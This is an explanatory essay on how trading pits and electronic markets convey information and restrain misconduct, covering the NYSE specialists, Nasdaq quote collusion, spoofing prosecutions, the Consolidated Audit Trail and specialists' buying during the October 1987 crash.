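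At the NYSE, people passed on this kind of information a little at a time. In 2003 Beunza and Millo watched a broker describe a large buy order to the specialist before handing it over. "I think it's a little heavy," the specialist answered, meaning that many others were already buying and the broker might do better to come back later. Another specialist told a broker that there was a lot of "machine buying", that Morgan was selling and that Merrill was interested. Traders called this "giving looks". This practice mattered most for large blocks of shares, because finding a buyer for a block requires revealing something about it, and whoever hears about it can trade on the news first.

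Intermediaries could also describe the type of seller without giving a name. Beunza and Millo take this point from the sociologist Aaron Pitluck, whose interviews with professional investors in Malaysia suggested that a partial description could calm a buyer's suspicions while still protecting the seller. MacKenzie found a similar etiquette among telephone brokers, who are not allowed to say what Deutsche Bank is doing but can sometimes mention "a big German".

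Pitluck's *Watching foreigners* qualifies the spread example by showing that people do not always back away from a trader they recognise as better informed. The small Malaysian firms he studied watched foreign investors closely but were willing to trade with them even when they thought the foreigners were skilled or well informed.

Customers least wanted brokers to recognise them when they were in trouble, which is also when that recognition would have been most informative to other traders. *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage* examines about 400 episodes between 1999 and 2014 in which asset managers had to sell many shares quickly. The sellers used 29 brokers on average, probably so that few of them would realise how much was for sale.

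### A microphone above the bond pit

Most evidence about reading a crowd comes from interviews, and traders may overrate their own instincts. Coval and Shumway measured the crowd's sound instead. In 1998 they pointed a directional microphone into Chicago's Treasury bond pit, which held over 400 people, from a 20-foot tower at its edge. They recorded the sound every second on 46 trading days between May and September, with an accidental gap in the middle, and collected 1,075,447 seconds of data. They used the opening and closing bells on the recording to match their clock to the exchange's.

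Coval and Shumway reasoned that shouting is tiring, so traders shout more when they are eager to trade at once, which happens when they expect trading to become more expensive soon. They derived four hypotheses from this. After the noise rose, prices should move more, depth should fall (meaning that an order of a given size should move the price further), and a larger share of trading should come from outside customers. While the pit was loud, traders who held large positions should accept worse prices to get rid of them.

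Customers mattered because pit traders suspected that outsiders' orders contained information the pit lacked. *Macro News, Risk-Free Rates, and the Intermediary* (Menkveld, Sarkar and van der Wel, 2007), a study of the same bond contract, gives some support for this suspicion, noting that customer orders tend to accompany lasting price changes.

The pit was always loud at the opening and the close, so Coval and Shumway first subtracted the usual noise for each moment of the day. To test whether the noise revealed anything a trader could not already read from the price boards, they controlled for recent price changes, trading volume, movements in Dow Jones futures and the time of day in their main tests. The exchange's handwritten trade records were too imprecise to analyze second by second, so they grouped the data into 17,590 one-minute intervals.

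The table gives their estimates for ordinary noise and for noise one standard deviation higher, which is roughly twice the sound level at each of the 128 frequencies they recorded. A tick is the smallest amount the price could move, worth $31.25 on one contract.

| What Coval and Shumway estimated | Ordinary noise | One standard deviation louder |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the price moves two ticks or more in the next minute | 3.70% | 4.33% |
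| Price change that accompanies a typical surge in customer orders | 0.11 ticks | 0.15 ticks |
| Customers' share of trading | 28.0% | 28.5% |
| Price concession per contract by a trader holding 1,000 contracts | $2.01 | $3.91 |

All four results went in the predicted direction, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance. They held up when Coval and Shumway left out the minutes around 148 scheduled news announcements, so the pit getting loud before expected news can't explain them.

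Coval and Shumway call the effects on volatility and depth large in economic terms as well, which seems generous. A much louder pit raised the chance of a sharp price move from about one minute in 27 to one in 23. This assumes a bigger jump in noise than usually occurred from one minute to the next; for a typical jump, the same model gives about one minute in 24 (4.15 per cent). In the simplest test of depth, customer orders alone explained 4.1 per cent of the variation in price changes, and adding the noise raised this to 4.6 per cent. Coval and Shumway describe the economic significance of the customer result as "somewhat poor" and see only moderate support for the fourth hypothesis.

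The microphone, however, measured only how loud the pit was. Traders standing there could also hear whose voice had cracked and see which broker had just walked in, so they probably learned more than these numbers suggest.

An episode from the year before the recording suggests that traders thought so too. In 1997 the Board of Trade moved to a new trading floor, where the pit for ten-year Treasury notes was 25 feet from the bond pit instead of beside it. Traders in the ten-year pit complained that they had less "feel" for what was happening in bonds, so the exchange put monitors in the middle of their pit showing live video from inside the bond pit. Nobody used them. Coval and Shumway conclude that the traders valued the sound and could not reconstruct it from other information. Alternatively, the traders may have missed the sound less than they had said, or been too busy to watch the monitors.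 Either way, the exchange had clearly misjudged what the traders would find useful, even though they could tell it in person what they were missing.

### Did listening make the market safer?

The study shows that noise predicted slightly worse trading conditions, but not that the market was safer because people could hear it. Some traders who heard the pit getting louder may have slowed down, or stepped in to trade with those who were desperate. Others may have widened their spreads or rushed to sell first, which would have helped bring about the trouble the noise predicted. Coval and Shumway did not observe how individual listeners reacted and had no silent pit for comparison. They write that further study is needed of how losing such information affects welfare.

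They do cite one piece of evidence that traders wanted a pit in difficult moments. Two other researchers found that while the German screens and the London pits were competing for trade in Bund futures, business tended to move towards the pits when prices were volatile. This fits the idea that a crowd is most informative when people are nervous, but it could also have happened because pit traders were more willing to take on large orders at such times.

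*From pit to electronic trading* (2015), a study of US Treasury futures, found that the move to screens brought much more trading but no rise in price volatility. If hearing the crowd had prevented much volatility, we might expect prices to have swung more after the crowd was gone. Many other things changed over the same period, so the result could hide a modest effect from losing the crowd, but a large effect seems unlikely.

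### Reading a screen

Traders kept looking for other people after they moved to screens. The anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom worked as a runner in Chicago and then, in 2000, trained as an electronic trader in London. In *Ambiguous Numbers* (2003), she argues that pits and screens both present the market as numbers that traders have to interpret. A screen gives them fewer clues. MacKenzie describes two coloured bars, one for bids and one for offers, with the quantity available at each price. If the quantity jumped from 471 to 971, traders assumed that a large trader had arrived.

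In *Out of the Pits*, Zaloom describes how her London colleagues, who traded German bond futures, invented opponents to explain what they saw. In the mornings they believed they were up against "the Germans", whom they suspected of getting inside information from the central bank. At one o'clock "Chicago" arrived, which they admired for its aggression. Some of this was sensible, since different people do trade at different hours. But a trader who was wrong about the Germans had no way to find out, whereas a pit trader who misjudged a neighbour could discover his mistake when he stood next to him again the next day.

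The firm also kept a loudspeaker connected to the Chicago pits. A man with a Midwestern accent called out prices and sometimes the name of a bank. When he announced that Merrill was selling, the London traders laughed, because they thought Merrill was always selling. The joke depended on knowing the bank's habits and on having somebody in Chicago who could still see who was trading.

Signals on a screen are also easier to fake. In a busy pit, traders could not always remember who had offered a price first, so the one who shouted loudest often got the trade. Shouting was worth the effort only for someone who wanted to deal. With a matching engine, eagerness makes no difference, and entering or cancelling a bid takes almost no effort. Traders use the word "spoofer" for someone who posts large bids or offers he does not intend to fill, to make others think the price is about to move. Zaloom's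 colleagues spent a lot of time looking for spoofers. The more skilled colleagues traded alongside the spoofers or called their bluff by selling into the false bids.

### Electronic substitutes for the crowd

The most literal substitute was software that played simulated pit noise, louder when trading was busier. MacKenzie reports that such programs could seem "too poor a substitute". Coval and Shumway's results suggest why. They found that real noise was informative even after accounting for trading volume, and a program that computes its noise from market activity leaves out that extra information. Live commentary came closer. On a sound studies blog, Adriana Knouf describes a service called Trader's Audio, in which someone on an exchange floor describes the day's trading so that listeners can judge the market's mood. According to Knouf, the commentator was in a frenzy during the Flash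 Crash of May 2010. Like the loudspeaker in London, this service depended on a trading floor.

Electronic markets have their own kind of noise, the stream of messages that add, change and cancel orders. Harris and Saad (2014), in *The Sound of Silence*, tested whether this stream could predict trouble as the noise of the pit had. They used 2003 data on Nasdaq, whose systems recorded every kind of message with a common clock, and controlled for past prices, volume and time of day. Changes in message traffic predicted changes in prices and in the quantities on offer up to 75 seconds ahead, but predicted trading costs only for large trades.

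This is the best evidence that a screen market can replace some of what the pit's noise revealed. The warning time is similar, as Coval and Shumway found that noise helped to predict volatility one to two minutes ahead. But anyone in the pit could hear the noise, whereas Harris and Saad present message traffic as a tool for high-frequency traders, whose programs can analyse it and act within seconds. Traders could not see some of the messages they studied, such as changes to hidden reserves of shares. The results are also from 2003, and it is unclear how well they apply now that programs send most of the messages.

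Another approach is to estimate m from the orders. In the earlier example, when the share was worth $101 and m was 0.2, 60 traders bought and 40 sold. The imbalance was 20 per cent of the total, equal to m. In 2011 the economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara proposed an indicator based on this idea, called VPIN. It divides trading into batches of equal volume, estimates how much of each batch was buying and how much was selling, and averages the imbalance over recent batches. They reported that VPIN had been unusually high in the hours before the Flash Crash. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this, finding that it peaked after the crash and that its apparent predictive power came mainly from a mechanical link with trading volume. Easley and his colleagues defended their method. The two sides disagreed partly about how to tell which trades were purchases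 and which were sales.

Trading volume alone can be a dangerous guide. Beunza and Millo recount that during the Flash Crash, a large selling program set its pace by trading volume, on the assumption that a busy market could absorb more. But volume also rises in a panic, as people pass unwanted contracts to one another, and the program could not distinguish this from healthy trading. Traders on a floor could have heard the difference, though they might not have stopped selling.

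Some venues restrict who may trade instead of trying to identify who is trading. A dark pool is a private trading venue that does not display its orders, and some exclude high-frequency traders. Brugler and Comerton-Forde, in *Differential access to dark markets and execution outcomes*, found that trades in the more restrictive pools leaked less information and carried less risk of adverse selection. They used the closure of some pools to show that the restrictions caused the difference. In the spread example, such a pool lowers m for everyone inside without anyone having to recognise the other trader. But these restrictions don't help anyone notice when a familiar member is behaving oddly on a particular day.

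People often still talk to each other when arranging unusual trades. *The Transition to Electronic Communications Networks in the Secondary Treasury Market* (Mizrach and Neely, 2006) says that electronic trading works best for standard, frequently traded assets, and that human brokers keep an advantage when the two sides must negotiate quantities or settlement details. Those brokers also supply what traders call colour, an informal account of who is doing what and how easy it would be to trade. When the NYSE closed its floor in March 2020, *Trading Loses 'Color'* (Flanagan, 2020) suggested that colour was perhaps the most valuable thing its human traders provided.

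The NYSE had already tried to move some of this onto a handheld computer. After the exchange redesigned its floor in 2008, brokers could trade from the device instead of walking from post to post. Beunza and Millo watched one broker use it. For any share, he could see the badge numbers of other interested brokers and tap one to send a message. He sent a question mark to a colleague, who replied within seconds, "just stray. sorry", meaning there was nothing useful to pass on.

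A broker could still ask who was trading and why, and could do so faster than on foot. But he had to think to ask, and choose whom to ask. In a crowd at the specialist's post, he would have overheard things nobody had meant to tell him. The broker and the exchange's managers both worried about the missing crowds. One official said the brokers' booths were as busy as a beehive, but that "cross pollination is not happening", because brokers and market makers no longer talked during ordinary trading.

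## Restraining misconduct through reputation

The crowds that the NYSE's brokers missed also helped traders learn which of their colleagues kept their word, because the same people met at the same post every day. In Chicago, a trader who cheated a neighbour in the morning would be standing beside him again in the afternoon, along with everyone the neighbour had told. Floor traders often say that this kept them honest. It probably did keep them fairly honest with each other, but not necessarily with their customers, who weren't on the floor to hear who had cheated.

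### How a crowd punished its members

Traders punished misconduct mainly by refusing to trade with the offender. In *The Social Structure of a National Securities Market* (1984), the sociologist Wayne Baker studied how this worked on an options exchange. Traders there expected each other to follow norms, such as not selling while prices were falling. Beunza and Millo recount that when traders ignored the norms for their own gain, their colleagues punished them by "freezing out" the offender.

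Traders could freeze somebody out with very little loss to themselves. In a busy pit, several traders often offered the same price at once, and the broker with the order could choose among them. He could ignore one trader for weeks, get the same price from another and never explain why. Traders could therefore punish offences too small for any exchange committee, such as lying about who had misheard the price in an out-trade. Through gossip, people whom the offender had never cheated came to shun him too. The accused got no hearing, and nothing stopped a crowd from freezing out someone it merely disliked.

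Baker found that everybody in a small crowd could watch and trade with everybody else, while larger crowds broke up into cliques whose members dealt mostly with each other. Twenty traders make 190 possible pairs, but the 400 or so in Chicago's bond pit made about 80,000, so somebody who had cheated on one side of a big pit might still find partners on the other. Option prices also fluctuated more in the larger crowds, although economists would normally expect more competition to make prices steadier. Baker attributed this to the fragmentation. But volatile options attract more traders, so part of the correlation may come from volatility enlarging the crowds.

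Another sociologist, Mitchel Abolafia, compared bond dealers, futures traders and NYSE specialists in *Making Markets* (1996) and found the specialists the most restrained. He described a culture of "rule veneration", in which people on the floor knew the exchange's rulebook and kept citing it to each other. The exchange also rewarded compliant specialists financially by giving them newly listed companies to trade.

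Abolafia writes that in the 1920s, NYSE specialists manipulated the shares they were responsible for and helped speculators drive prices down. They met each other every day then too, so daily contact was evidently not enough to restrain them. The formal controls that the exchange added over the following decades seem to account for much of the later improvement, which complicates any claim that informal norms alone restrained misconduct.

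### When cheating does not pay

A short calculation shows when the threat of being frozen out should work. Suppose a trader earns V dollars a day because colleagues are willing to deal with him. He has one chance to cheat for a gain of G dollars. If he takes it, there is a probability q that the others will catch him and refuse to trade with him from the next day on. Let d be the value today of a dollar he expects to earn tomorrow. It is slightly less than one because he prefers money sooner and might leave the market anyway. His future earnings from staying welcome are then worth

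dV + d²V + d³V + … = dV/(1 − d).

Cheating gives him a probability q of losing that amount, so it is not worth his while if

G < qdV/(1 − d).

With V = $2,000 and d = 0.99, his future in the pit is worth $198,000. If the others have an even chance of catching him (q = 0.5), he should turn down any dishonest gain below $99,000. That would deter most everyday cheating, since few single trades offered close to that much.

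The result is very sensitive to d. A value of 0.99 is roughly right for a trader with a 1 per cent chance each day of leaving for good. For a more settled trader, with d = 0.999, the threshold rises to $999,000. If he knows that the pit will close after another 20 trading days, it falls to about $18,000, even with d at 0.99. Concern for reputation does little to restrain traders who are about to leave, and when an exchange announced the closure of its pits, every trader in them was in that position.

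Anonymous electronic trading removes the restraint altogether. Traders don't know whom they are dealing with, so those who are cheated may not know whom to blame, and q falls. Even if they find out, they can't avoid the offender's orders while continuing to trade on the exchange. V includes only the earnings that depend on other people's willingness to deal with him. On an anonymous exchange those earnings are zero, so the threshold is also zero, however likely the others are to catch him. He may still fear a regulator.

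Trading on screens does not by itself remove the restraint of reputation. Beunza and Millo cite a 2002 study in which Karin Knorr Cetina and Urs Bruegger argued that intermediaries could still build relationships and enforce norms after moving to electronic trading. The currency dealers they studied typed messages to counterparties they could identify and could refuse to deal with next time.

### What the closeness sheltered

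The same calculation applies to a trader who sees his neighbour cheat a customer. If the crowd would freeze out an informer, and has an even chance of discovering who informed, reporting the neighbour has an expected cost of $99,000. The customer is probably a stranger and will never know. Traders therefore had an incentive to say nothing, although some members did speak up, as they did about the arranged corn trades at the Chicago Board of Trade.

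The FBI apparently concluded that it could not learn much from outside. For about two years in the late 1980s, its agents posed as traders at Chicago's two big futures exchanges, making friends in the pits and secretly recording them. In August 1989 prosecutors charged 46 people. Juries later convicted some and acquitted others, so the charges are not a reliable measure of how much cheating there was.

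One pattern that prosecutors described began with an honest mistake. A broker made an error that would have cost him money, and a friendly trader nearby absorbed the loss. The broker later returned the favour by giving the trader a profitable trade against a customer's order. The two men had shown each other the kind of reliability that floor traders are proud of, but the customer got a slightly worse price, on a ticket that looked normal.

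At the NYSE, the misconduct came from the specialists whose restraint Abolafia had admired. When one customer's buy order and another's sell order were both waiting, a specialist was supposed to pair them. Instead, some bought from the seller and sold to the buyer at a higher price. On 1,000 shares, a five-cent difference per share made the specialist $50 at no risk. Others traded for their own account ahead of customers' orders. In March 2004 the five largest specialist firms agreed to pay about $242 million to settle charges by the SEC and the exchange covering 1999 to 2003. About $154 million of this repaid improper gains, and the rest was penalties.

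These were largely orders sent by wire, so the customers had no floor broker at the post. A specialist who treated a broker in the crowd that way would have had to face him again the next morning. Specialists therefore had a reason to treat brokers better than absent customers, though the settlement does not prove that they did. Regulators also took about four years to stop the practice, even though the exchange's own electronic records could reveal it. In 2005 the SEC brought a case against the NYSE itself for failing to police its specialists.

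Nasdaq's dealers traded by telephone and screen rather than on a shared floor, but they knew each other and needed each other's business. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz found that in 70 of 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. That left only quarters, so the spread in those shares was at least 25 cents. A customer who bought and resold 1,000 shares paid $125 more than they would have with a spread of one eighth.

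Christie and Schultz observed quotes that were hard to explain without an agreement, but they could not observe an agreement directly. Newspapers reported their finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a follow-up study with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz found that dealers in several of the biggest shares, including Microsoft and Cisco, began using odd eighths on 27 May, and that spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. These changes made an innocent explanation less likely.

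An SEC investigation found that dealers who narrowed the spread had faced harassing telephone calls and colleagues who would not trade with them. Baker saw the same penalty on the options floor, but these dealers used it to punish competition. Thirty-seven firms paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit by investors.

The currency dealers' relationships had the same weakness. In November 2014 regulators fined six banks more than $4 billion after traders at rival banks had shared customers' orders and coordinated their trading in online chat rooms, including one that its members called "The Cartel". Reputation reliably protects the people who can impose the penalty, but it protects customers only if the insiders care about them or fear someone who does.

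### Surveillance in place of neighbours

An electronic exchange has to rely on rules and on people who search the records for violations. Spoofing, which Zaloom's colleagues in London spent so much time looking for, shows how this differs from a pit. In a pit, somebody could have accepted a spoofer's false bid before he withdrew it, and everyone nearby would have remembered him.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing on US futures markets, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade takes place. Intent is hard to prove because honest traders also cancel most of their electronic orders as prices change. In the first criminal trial under the law, in 2015, a jury convicted Michael Coscia, who had made about $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks. The records showed what his software had done, but some of the evidence of its purpose came from the programmer who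 wrote it, who testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy".

Surveillance is also slow. Navinder Sarao traded Chicago futures from his parents' house in west London, with no colleagues whose disapproval might have restrained him. CME staff had questioned him about his orders by spring 2010, but he carried on, and police did not arrest him until April 2015. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud. Traders at JPMorgan placed hundreds of thousands of deceptive orders in metals and Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016, and the bank did not settle with US authorities until 2020. Traders in a pit could have stopped dealing with any of these people within a week, if they had noticed the misconduct and objected to it.

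But regulators can impose much larger penalties than a crowd can. JPMorgan paid $920 million, including $172 million that authorities counted as its gains from the scheme. If a bank expects to pay on that scale if caught, cheating stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds 172/920, or about 19 per cent. This calculation ignores the value of keeping the money for several years before paying. It also treats the bank as one person, when the traders who collect bonuses from a scheme may have left before the bank pays.

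Offenders can be caught that often only if trading records are good, and for shares they were poor for a long time. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, explains that the CFTC gathered the futures data within a few weeks because all the trading had taken place on one exchange. For shares, a dedicated SEC team needed three months because each exchange had its own formats and databases. Even then, the team mostly analysed the data minute by minute, although many firms were trading in milliseconds.

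The older records were created partly because of the Nasdaq scandal. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a settled order of 1996 required Nasdaq's parent association to build an accurate, time-sequenced record of orders and trades. Options exchanges had to build one after a similar order in 2000. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to create a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, covering orders in shares and options across the whole US market. The exchanges declared it complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the Flash Crash. The SEC had expected an annual running cost of about $56 million, but the 2025 budget was $248 million, partly because trading had grown far more than expected.

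Since then, the SEC has been cutting the system back and trying to settle who should pay for it. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that an appeals court struck down the funding arrangement in July 2025 but left the system intact. The SEC approved a temporary replacement in March 2026. The exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the cost of a trade, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and asking Congress to fund it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) says the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

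Some of the cuts affect what investigators can find. To protect privacy, the SEC has let the exchanges remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth, so an investigator who spots a suspicious pattern has to use other sources, including an older system of requests to brokers, to learn who was behind it. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) describes a change that lets the exchanges delete data more than three years old. JPMorgan's spoofing was in futures, which the audit trail does not cover, but if a scheme in shares lasted as long, the exchanges could delete the early evidence before the scheme ended.

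The November proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by a tenth of a second, which is long enough for a program to post an order and cancel it. When the firms' records conflict, the time stamps may not show who acted first.

Even so, electronic records are a huge improvement on handwritten cards with times accurate to the minute. Foresight, which argues that automation weakened the enforcement of norms, accepts that these records have made surveillance more effective. Customers have probably benefited, since surveillance can protect people who were never on the floor. Professional traders may have lost some protection from each other. There is no count of the cheating that pit traders deterred or concealed, so it is impossible to say which effect is larger.

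### A trade that broke no trading rule

Nobody disputed what Citigroup's bond traders did in London in August 2004, so better records would not have helped much. Banks traded European government bonds on MTS, an electronic platform where dealers had to display firm prices for several hours a day. This left all of them exposed if somebody sold to every dealer at once, and they relied on an understanding that nobody would.

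On the morning of 2 August, Citigroup's traders sold almost €13 billion of bonds in under two minutes. Prices dropped, and some dealers stopped quoting. Within about an hour, the traders had bought back some €4 billion of bonds at the lower prices.

Other banks were furious, but Citigroup had traded at prices the dealers themselves had displayed. In June 2005 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK regulator, fined Citigroup £4 million and made it give up nearly £10 million of profit. The regulator relied on two general principles, which require a firm to act with due skill, care and diligence and to control its risks. It did not accuse the bank of market abuse.

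A broad principle can therefore partly replace a norm, since it covers conduct that nobody thought to prohibit. But the regulator took almost eleven months to apply it, and firms could not know beforehand exactly what it prohibited. The dealers could protect themselves more quickly by displaying fewer bonds or by no longer quoting. Foresight warns that in markets where traders cannot back away from the prices they show, they may decide not to take part if they can't count on each other's restraint.

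## Trading against a falling market

Dealers on MTS could stop quoting to protect themselves, but a specialist at the NYSE was not supposed to. If people at the post wanted to sell a stock and nobody wanted to buy it, the specialist had to buy some himself, at a price not far below the last one. Investigators went through the specialists' trading records after the crash of October 1987, so it is possible to check how well specialists met this obligation when it was hardest to meet.

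### The duty and what paid for it

The exchange's Rule 104, quoted in GAO's *Financial Markets*, required specialists to maintain a "fair and orderly market" and to soften any "temporary disparity between supply and demand". According to *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2018), their most important specific duty was price continuity, which meant keeping the price of each trade close to that of the one before. Specialists also had a negative obligation to stay out of trades that customers could make with each other.

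Suppose the last sale was at $50 and the best bid from any customer was $49, for 10,000 shares. If somebody sold 10,000 shares at the market price, the price would drop by a dollar. The specialist was supposed to buy them at, say, $49.75, and hope that more buyers would turn up.

The specialist could afford to buy in a falling market because he could see the unfilled orders, which most other people could not. In the example, he knew that if no better buyer came, he could resell the shares at $49 and lose $7,500, unless the customer bidding $49 cancelled first. Someone who couldn't see that bid couldn't tell how much they might lose. The specialist also earned the spread on many ordinary trades, because trading in the share took place at his post, and those profits helped to cover his losses on bad days.

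### How a specialist runs out of money

Suppose the price keeps falling. The specialist starts with $1.5 million of his own money and no shares. He buys 10,000 shares at $49, another 10,000 at $48 and so on. His bank lends him the rest, as long as his capital after losses is at least a quarter of the value of the shares he holds.

| Price | Shares held | Loss so far | Capital left | Capital the bank requires |
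|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45 | 50,000 | $100,000 | $1,400,000 | $562,500 |
| $40 | 100,000 | $450,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $39 | 110,000 | $550,000 | $950,000 | $1,072,500 |

At $39 he has to stop buying and may have to sell, which would push the price down further. He still has almost two thirds of his capital. If he buys q shares at a time and pays a dollar less per share each time, then after n purchases he has lost q × n(n − 1)/2 dollars, so he loses roughly four times as much in a fall that lasts twice as long.

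Buying more at each step would steady the price better at first, but if he bought 20,000 shares at a time, he would reach the bank's limit at $44. If the bank grew nervous and asked for 30 per cent instead of 25, he would have to stop at $40 even with the smaller purchases.

A specialist who buys as the price falls is betting that the fall is temporary. If the price recovers from $40 to $46, he earns $150,000 on the 100,000 shares he bought at an average of $44.50.

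### What the rule left to the specialist

Rule 104 required an orderly market only "in so far as reasonably practicable". It didn't specify how many shares a specialist had to buy or when he had done enough. He had to trade, but he largely decided how much of his own money to risk when the market was falling.

Other people could influence that decision. Ketchum (1988) explains in a memo to the SEC's chairman, *Implementation of the Division's and the Commission's Recommendations*, that floor brokers rated the specialists in quarterly questionnaires, and that the exchange based its evaluations on them. Since the exchange gave new listings to specialists it approved of, one who let the brokers down in a crisis could lose business for years. Pride in a well-run stock may also have mattered, but trading records don't show it.

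### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell by 22.6 per cent. The Brady Task Force (1988), which President Reagan appointed to investigate, found that NYSE specialists were net buyers of about $286 million of shares over the previous three trading days and almost $486 million on the Monday. They bought heavily in the first hour and a half, at considerable cost to themselves, and most still seem to have been buying in the last hour, though in smaller amounts.

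This was a lot of money for the specialists but little compared with the selling. Financial History (2018) reports that the managers of General Motors' pension fund sent the exchange thirteen orders to sell 2 million shares each, worth almost $1.1 billion in all. The specialists' combined purchases were less than half of what this one fund sold.

The total also does not show that some specialists sold more than they bought. In a sample of 50 large companies' shares, 30 per cent of specialists did so on the Monday. Ten per cent ended the day short, meaning they had sold shares they did not own and would profit if prices fell further. For 31 shares with detailed records, the task force judged whether the specialist had worked against the market's movements or added to them.

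| Specialist's trading | 19 October | 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Generally worked against the trend | 18 shares | 12 shares |
| Generally reinforced the trend | 8 shares | 12 shares |
| Took only limited positions | 5 shares | 7 shares |

The same rule applied to all 31 specialists' posts, so it cannot explain the differences. Some specialists probably faced heavier selling, and some had used up their money on the Monday morning. But the task force concluded that others still had money and chose not to spend it. It found this understandable, given "what must have seemed a hopeless attempt" to stop the fall.

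On the Tuesday, specialists sold more than $450 million of shares, nearly as much as they had bought the day before. Selling was not always wrong, because the Dow rose by about 100 points that day. However, roughly a third of the specialists in the larger sample opened their stocks well above Monday's closing price, and prices then quickly fell back. The task force called these apparent misjudgments. That description may be generous, because a specialist who still held Monday's shares would gain from selling them at a high opening price.

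A specialist could also avoid buying by not opening a stock for trading. *10 Years After*, a later review of the crash, notes that many NYSE specialists did not open their stocks during the first hour on Monday. Some of this delay was legitimate, since specialists had far more sellers than buyers and needed time to find a price.

Nasdaq's dealers had no duty to keep trading orderly. Some formally withdrew that week, and others stopped answering their telephones. The Brady Task Force could not determine how many ignored calls on purpose, because calls also overwhelmed dealers who were willing to trade. Many reportedly would trade only the minimum of 100 shares, when they normally traded hundreds or thousands. Some left a computer system that automatically filled small orders at their quoted prices. Leaving it reduced the number of shares they had to trade from 1,000 to 100. The following year,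 the association that ran Nasdaq required dealers in its larger stocks to take part in that system, which filled orders even if a dealer did not answer the telephone.

Chicago's locals, the pit traders who dealt for themselves, had no duty to buy, but they bought a net 1,743 contracts on the Monday, worth $221 million, mostly while prices were falling. That was almost half the value of the specialists' purchases, but only about 1 per cent of the day's trading in the contract. By mid-afternoon the locals had mostly stopped, and from then until Tuesday's close they sold slightly more than they bought. GAO reports that some floor traders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange withdrew and that others had to sell their exchange seats to cover their losses.

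There was some informal buying, but it seems to have run out at about the same time as the buying the NYSE's rule required. Both kinds of buyer depended on credit. On the Tuesday, some market makers cut back because they feared their banks would withdraw loans, even though the Federal Reserve had promised before the opening to supply the financial system with money.

Regulators responded by trying to make the duty stricter. The SEC staff report *The October 1987 Market Break* (1988) urged the NYSE to measure specialists against objective standards and compare them with each other. The exchange had been reluctant to rank them, and punished only those whose scores fell below a fixed level. By March 1988 it had taken five stocks away from four specialist firms, Ketchum reports. One of the stocks was E.F. Hutton, a brokerage that was about to leave the exchange, so the NYSE also took away A.G.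 Edwards to make the penalty meaningful. The SEC staff had also suggested creating new specialist posts to help cope with computer-driven trading, according to the Los Angeles Times article *SEC Study Says Market Has Become Even More Volatile*.

### Weaker duties and paid contracts

Exchanges could demand a lot from specialists only while the specialist's role was profitable. After Regulation NMS, trading in NYSE-listed shares spread to many other venues. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee found that this competition had removed much of the profit and, with it, the exchanges' power to impose serious obligations. Electronic trading firms now supply most quotes voluntarily. They earn the spread when markets are calm but have no duty to keep quoting in turbulent ones, and some withdrew during the Flash Crash.

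The NYSE's designated market makers still have a general duty to help keep trading orderly, but the measurable part is modest. According to Bessembinder and colleagues, these firms must quote both a buying and a selling price at all times. They must also match the best price in the country for 10 per cent of the time in stocks that trade at least a million shares a day, and for 15 per cent of the time in less active stocks. Ten per cent of a trading day is 39 minutes, so a firm could meet this target and still keep well away from the best price throughout a crash.

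Until 2010, a market maker could meet a duty to quote continuously without offering anybody a realistic trade. It could bid one cent for a share and offer to sell it at $100,000. Traders call these stub quotes. Nobody expected to use them, but some orders traded against them in the Flash Crash when no other quotes were left. In November 2010 the SEC approved rules to ban them. For most of the day, a market maker's bid for most large companies' shares had to be within 8 per cent of the best bid in the country. The limits were wider near the opening and close, and the limit for many smaller companies was 30 per cent.

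The ban removed the absurd prices, but it does not require anyone to slow a fall. If the best bid is $50, a market maker has to bid at least $46, but if the best bid drops to $40, a bid of $36.80 is enough. A market maker can therefore follow the price all the way down, whereas a specialist had to keep the next price close to the last one.

Some exchanges and companies pay firms to promise more. On the Paris exchange in 2013, market makers under contract paid lower fees in return for quoting on both sides for 95 per cent of the day, although not necessarily at good prices. In Chile, a company can hire a market maker that must keep the spread below 3 per cent. According to *Tax Incentives for Designated Market Makers* (Van Kervel, Larraín and Sabat, 2025), this obligation ends for the day once the firm has bought and sold a total of $25,000. The average trade in the paper's data was $30,000,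 so a single large seller could use up most of what the contract guarantees. The limit keeps the contract affordable by removing most of the risk that a specialist had to take.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee suggested that exchanges raise both the fee for taking someone else's quote and the payment for supplying one when markets are turbulent, much as some industries charge more at peak hours. But the committee accepted that in some sudden crises traders would leave whatever the incentive, and noted that the old obligations had also had limited effect in extreme conditions because the risks were too great.

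### Do obligations still help?

On ordinary days, contracts that require more of market makers and pay them more seem to narrow the spread between buying and selling prices. Bessembinder and colleagues tested this using an NYSE rule. When a company's average trading volume falls below a million shares a day, its market maker has to match the best price more often the next month and earns a slightly larger payment per share. Companies just above and just below this threshold are otherwise much alike. Among 756 companies between September 2009 and December 2013, the stronger contract narrowed the spread by 0.94 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), from a typical 10 or 11. The researchers found no such effect at 0.5 million or 1.5 million shares, where the contract doesn't change.

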